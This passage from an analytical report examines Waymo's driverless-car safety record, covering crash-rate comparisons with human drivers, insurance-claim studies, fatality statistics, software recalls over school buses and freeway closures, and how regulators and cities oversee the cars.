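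The two benchmarks also cover different places. Waymo's is more than five times as high as the one from IIHS. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower Waymo's from 6.71 to about 4.6, and geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo was then driving roughly within the city. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. This matches their driving better, but it makes the San Francisco result unusually dependent on Waymo's weighting. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defend the wider area as easier to define and still a reasonable comparison.

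### Which crashes the cars avoid

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the human benchmark. They had been in two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total. There were 88 of these, 48% fewer than the expected 169.

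In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures support the explanation that software can prevent a car's own errors, such as running a red light, but has little influence over a driver behind who is looking at a phone.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it could include companies that don't publish theirs. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human-driven cars do both equally often. Abrupt braking could explain the difference if it caused drivers behind to hit the automated cars. In that case, Waymos should be struck more often per mile than other cars, but in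 the IIHS data they are not.

The evidence on cyclists is less consistent. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with them (nine, compared with 65 at the human rate), but IIHS found three police-reportable crashes, slightly more than the human rate would predict. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's result.

### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using third-party liability claims instead of police records. People make these claims against a vehicle's insurer for damage or injury. The human benchmark came from claims against privately owned cars in the same zip codes. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. Chen and Shladover objected that the human rate depended on estimates of how far the insured people drove,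 and that pooling San Francisco with Phoenix hid any difference between them.

A larger study followed, covering 25.3 million miles in four cities. Jang reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. Property damage claims were 88% below the human benchmark and injury claims were 92% below it, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. The injury figure is imprecise because it is based on only two claims, but even seven claims, about the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would be a reduction of around 70%.

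Claims partly reflect fault, which is not recorded in Waymo's crash counts, so the study adds new evidence. But it is not an independent check on the company, because Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage data, and four of the larger study's six authors also worked on Waymo's crash-rate papers.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies and chose which outcomes to measure and which adjustments to make. The company points to peer review in journals and publishes the underlying data, including the identification number of every crash and the miles driven in each small area, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But even IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

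Operators' descriptions of crashes can be misleading. Jang had a language model classify the descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it relied on the operator's account. This is a good reason to distrust fine judgments about which vehicle hit the other, but such errors could hardly reverse the overall result. For Waymo's injury rate to equal the benchmark, the company would have to be concealing more than 800 injury crashes or overstating its mileage more than fivefold.

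Critics also complain that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It uses its reference driver for that comparison instead. The average is the right benchmark for estimating how injuries would change if Waymos replaced the traffic now on the road, but it cannot show that the cars drive as well as a good driver would.

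Chen and Shladover tried a more demanding comparison, with professional drivers, using Uber's 2020 data for San Francisco. Driverless Waymos had fewer crashes per mile than Uber's drivers and driverless Cruise cars had more, but Chen and Shladover judged the samples too small for a conclusion. Uber heavily redacted its next annual report, which made the comparison hard to repeat.

Many human drivers also have old cars without automatic braking. The larger Swiss Re study therefore included a second benchmark, limited to vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Compared with these vehicles, Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injury. Both were two percentage points lower than under the first benchmark, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

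Empty cars affect the comparison more, because about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard to be hurt. In Jang's sample, which includes other companies, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 44% of those in which the car had a passenger. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 59%. Both adjustments are deliberately harsh, and the airbag figures suggest that they go too far, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

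The benchmark does not adjust for some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving, such as time of day, because the data do not exist. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night. Crash rates are higher at night, so the lack of adjustment probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison.

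The most important gap is freeways. Waymo's benchmark excludes them, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to analyze them separately. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo's 82% figure therefore does not show whether its cars belonged on freeways, the question California faced in November 2026.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that estimating their rate takes far more miles than estimating the rate of injuries. A common calculation assumes a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the low end of the range that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the years since 2014. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). A fleet with no fatal crashes can show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below the human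 rate if this chance, calculated at the human rate, is no more than 5%. This requires *rN* to be at least ln 20, or about 3.0, so the fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by the end of 2025. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

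Two fatal crashes raise the distance needed to establish a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles from 275 million miles to about 578 million. That benchmark is an imperfect comparison because it covers deaths on all roads, while Waymo counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets. IIHS recorded 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

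Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but includes them among the three crashes with a serious injury or worse. Unless a police report was missing, the number of fatal crashes was probably two or three. If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were the same as that of human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%. The record is better than expected, but the difference could still be luck. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, has long argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to support claims about deaths, and on these figures she is still narrowly right.

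The evidence that the cars prevent deaths is therefore indirect. It consists of the Chandler simulations and the large fall in serious injuries, which have many of the same causes as deaths. But if both known fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious crashes, the fall is mostly in injuries that people survived. In both fatal crashes, a human driver ran into the traffic ahead, which is the kind of crash Waymo has reduced least.

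## What happens when the cars fail on the road

Police can ticket a human driver who passes a stopped school bus, and the matter usually ends there. But if a Waymo does it, every car with the same software may do it again, so the correction has to reach the whole fleet.

Waymo's own monitoring, a crash report to NHTSA, a police ticket or a passenger's video can reveal a failure. Waymo's Field Safety Committee can then restrict where the cars drive or send out an early software change. The Safety Board, the executives who approve releases, decides whether the problem is a safety defect that calls for a recall. Waymo owns the cars and carries out software recalls by updating them itself, without sending them to a garage, sometimes weeks before it files the formal notice. NHTSA can open its own investigation, order a recall, or start a "recall query" to check whether an earlier repair worked.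 It does not approve driverless software in advance. In California, the state issues the permits and can restrict or suspend them.

The table lists Waymo's main recalls.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudging the path of a towed pickup | 444 | Software |
| June 2024 | Hitting a utility pole | 672 | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software |
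| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software, now under federal review |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software and new procedures |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development, with freeway rides suspended |
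| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software |

### Two simple repairs in Phoenix

Waymo's first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward, at an angle that put it across both a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had predicted the pickup's path wrongly because of the odd angle between the two vehicles. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo had updated the software across its entire fleet by January 12, 2024.

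In May 2024 an empty Waymo on its way to a passenger hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph. The software had underestimated how much damage hitting the pole would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo corrected both errors.

The process worked well here because each crash was obvious and had a cause that engineers could isolate. The second collision with the pickup also showed, on a small scale, how quickly two cars with the same software can make the same mistake.

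### School buses

State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus as children got off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred.

Waymo explained the failure in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had an older feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature was harmless until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's approval process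 did not catch the interaction between the feature and the new release.

The first known case was on September 22. Waymo finished updating the cars eight weeks later, on November 17. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It did not file the recall until December 10. In the meantime, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had emailed to ask whether Waymo had stopped driving during the hours when Austin's school district had asked it to, and whether it planned a recall.

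Austin's schools had documented 23 violations by late January, and Education Week (2026) reported that they continued after the recall. In at least one, on January 12, the car acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer, an error the December repair could not have prevented. The assistant was in Michigan, not overseas. According to the NTSB, five human drivers also passed the same bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to check whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents from its public notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an anonymous blog post that quotes the filing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations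 since March.

Knowing only that most of the incidents came after the repair is not enough to judge how well it worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. Between the repair and the start of the query, a growing fleet drove well over 150 million miles, even leaving out the summer holidays. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate per mile, and NHTSA's count covers the whole period, roughly nine in ten incidents would have come after the repair. A share of just over half would therefore mean that the repair removed most of the problem, while a share near nine in ten would mean that it achieved very little. Without the exact share, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which is right. Still, the repair clearly did not achieve the recall's purpose of ending the violations.

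### Freeway construction zones

The first freeway failures were in Phoenix, where six Waymos drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognize closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered a construction area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by a passenger who described a car that went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

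Waymo filed a recall on June 17 and amended it on July 2. The amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Avoiding those hazards can conflict with avoiding construction zones, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. The new software gave construction zones more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

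According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on June 25, and all the cars had the new software by June 29, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, did not report the return to freeways until July 29, and Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways a few days after that. Waymo may have started elsewhere or without public passengers, but the filing has no details on this.

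The repair did not fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9.

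On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. The agency called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before the DMV will lift the restriction. The same day, the company suspended freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Neither step became widely known until November 17.

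Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo called the circumstances unusual, reported no collisions or injuries, and had no final repair. The other concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) described the collision that led to it, in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, the number in June.

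At the end of November the freeway repair was still in development, and the ban and the nationwide suspension remained in place. Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume.

Waymo responded more slowly in the fall than in the spring. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. In the fall it had eight incidents in just over five weeks, then three more, before it suspended freeway rides on the day the DMV stepped in. If it tried narrower limits first, they were not enough. The delay makes it hard to argue that the DMV should have left the decision to the company. The absence of collisions helps Waymo's case only a little, because construction zones have workers on foot, and one could be hit after only a few near misses.

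### Floods, a power cut and violations without crashes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded that day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company filed a recall in May, but NHTSA reminded it that the notice still had to describe a permanent repair.

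A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, put traffic signals out across much of the city, and Waymos stopped at intersections and blocked traffic until the company suspended service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to cars that could not drive without working signals. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. It said so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in the road.

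If that is right, the software worked at most intersections, but the support system failed. A small remote staff is enough when cars need help at different times, but it can be overwhelmed when a single event causes hundreds of cars to request help at once. This risk can't be predicted from the average number of requests per mile.

All of these conditions are rare in ordinary driving, so failures are better measured per encounter than per mile. Waymo's 12 school bus citations came from about two months of driving, or one for every 1.5 million miles, but a car encounters few stopped school buses. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the share of those encounters in which a Waymo drove on, or the equivalent figure for construction closures. The Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall, but Waymo left the comparison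 out of its notice.

A software fault can reach thousands of cars in a few weeks, as the one in the August 2025 release did. A repair can spread just as fast, which is an advantage over human drivers, who can't all be retrained in 12 days. But the first repairs for school buses and construction zones were not enough. These problems are harder to fix than misjudging a tow truck was. Road closures come in many layouts, and the software must balance the danger of entering one against the danger of stopping in traffic.

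Most of these failures also do not appear in the crash statistics. The school bus, flood and freeway recalls involved no reported injuries, so the failures behind them did not change Waymo's injury rate, and its benchmark leaves out freeways in any case. The recalls concerned dangerous behavior that had not yet hurt anyone, so they do not contradict Waymo's good crash record, which measures harm that has occurred, mostly on city streets.

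### Who can stop the cars

San Francisco's fire department was among the first to object to the cars. By August 2023 it had logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars from Waymo or its rival Cruise interfered with its work, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, said it was not her crews' job to babysit the cars. But California gives cities no say over permits, and the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one that month to let both companies expand.

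Besides emergencies, the debate was about jobs and access for disabled riders. The Teamsters, a union that represents many delivery and truck drivers, argue that driverless vehicles threaten their members' jobs and are unsafe without a human aboard. Many blind riders support the cars because the cars let them travel alone and human drivers sometimes refuse to take guide dogs. Riders who need to stay in their wheelchairs have gained less, since the standard Waymo cannot carry them.

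Cruise lost its permits less than three months after the vote. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the whole video for officials over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV suspended the permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

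Waymo has handled its crashes more openly than Cruise did. It says it contacted NHTSA the same day one of its cars hit the girl in Santa Monica, and it explains its errors in some detail in its recall notices. That difference probably helps explain why the DMV took away only Waymo's access to freeways, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service. But Waymo has also fought to keep safety information confidential. In January 2022, after somebody requested its permit application under California's public records law, it sued the DMV to stop the release of parts of it, including how its cars deal with emergencies and how it analyzes crashes. Waymo argued that those parts contained trade secrets, and a court sided with the company the next month. Competitors might well have learned something from them, but the firefighters and city officials who had to deal with the cars might have too.

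Until recently the police in California could not easily penalize a car with no driver. In September 2025 officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record of violations that don't cause a crash. The law also requires companies to give emergency workers a way to speak to someone through the car, and to move their cars out of an area when officials order it. Austin could already issue tickets, and its schools sent Waymo many $300 citations. The sums were trivial for a company that had just raised billions of dollars, and the evidence from the bus cameras mattered more.

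Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop driving during school hours and were still asking in January, but they could not force it to stop. A 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. Cities argue that they know their own streets and have to deal with the cars that block them, while companies answer that the same software cannot follow different rules in every town. A bill to give California's cities more control failed in 2024.

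The companies make a similar argument against separate state rules. NHTSA has traditionally regulated how vehicles are built and perform, while states license drivers and set traffic laws, but software that drives falls under both federal and state authority. Waymo wants a national framework. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require companies to prepare safety cases and would override state rules on how automated vehicles perform.

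A single federal standard makes sense for the design of software that crosses state lines, but the events of 2026 are a good argument for letting states keep the power to restrict permits. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways six days after the cars entered the closure on US 101. NHTSA opened its query into the school bus repair nearly a year after Waymo finished the repair, and a query does not take any cars off the road. But the DMV's order applied only in California, and passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin depended on Waymo to apply the same restriction there.
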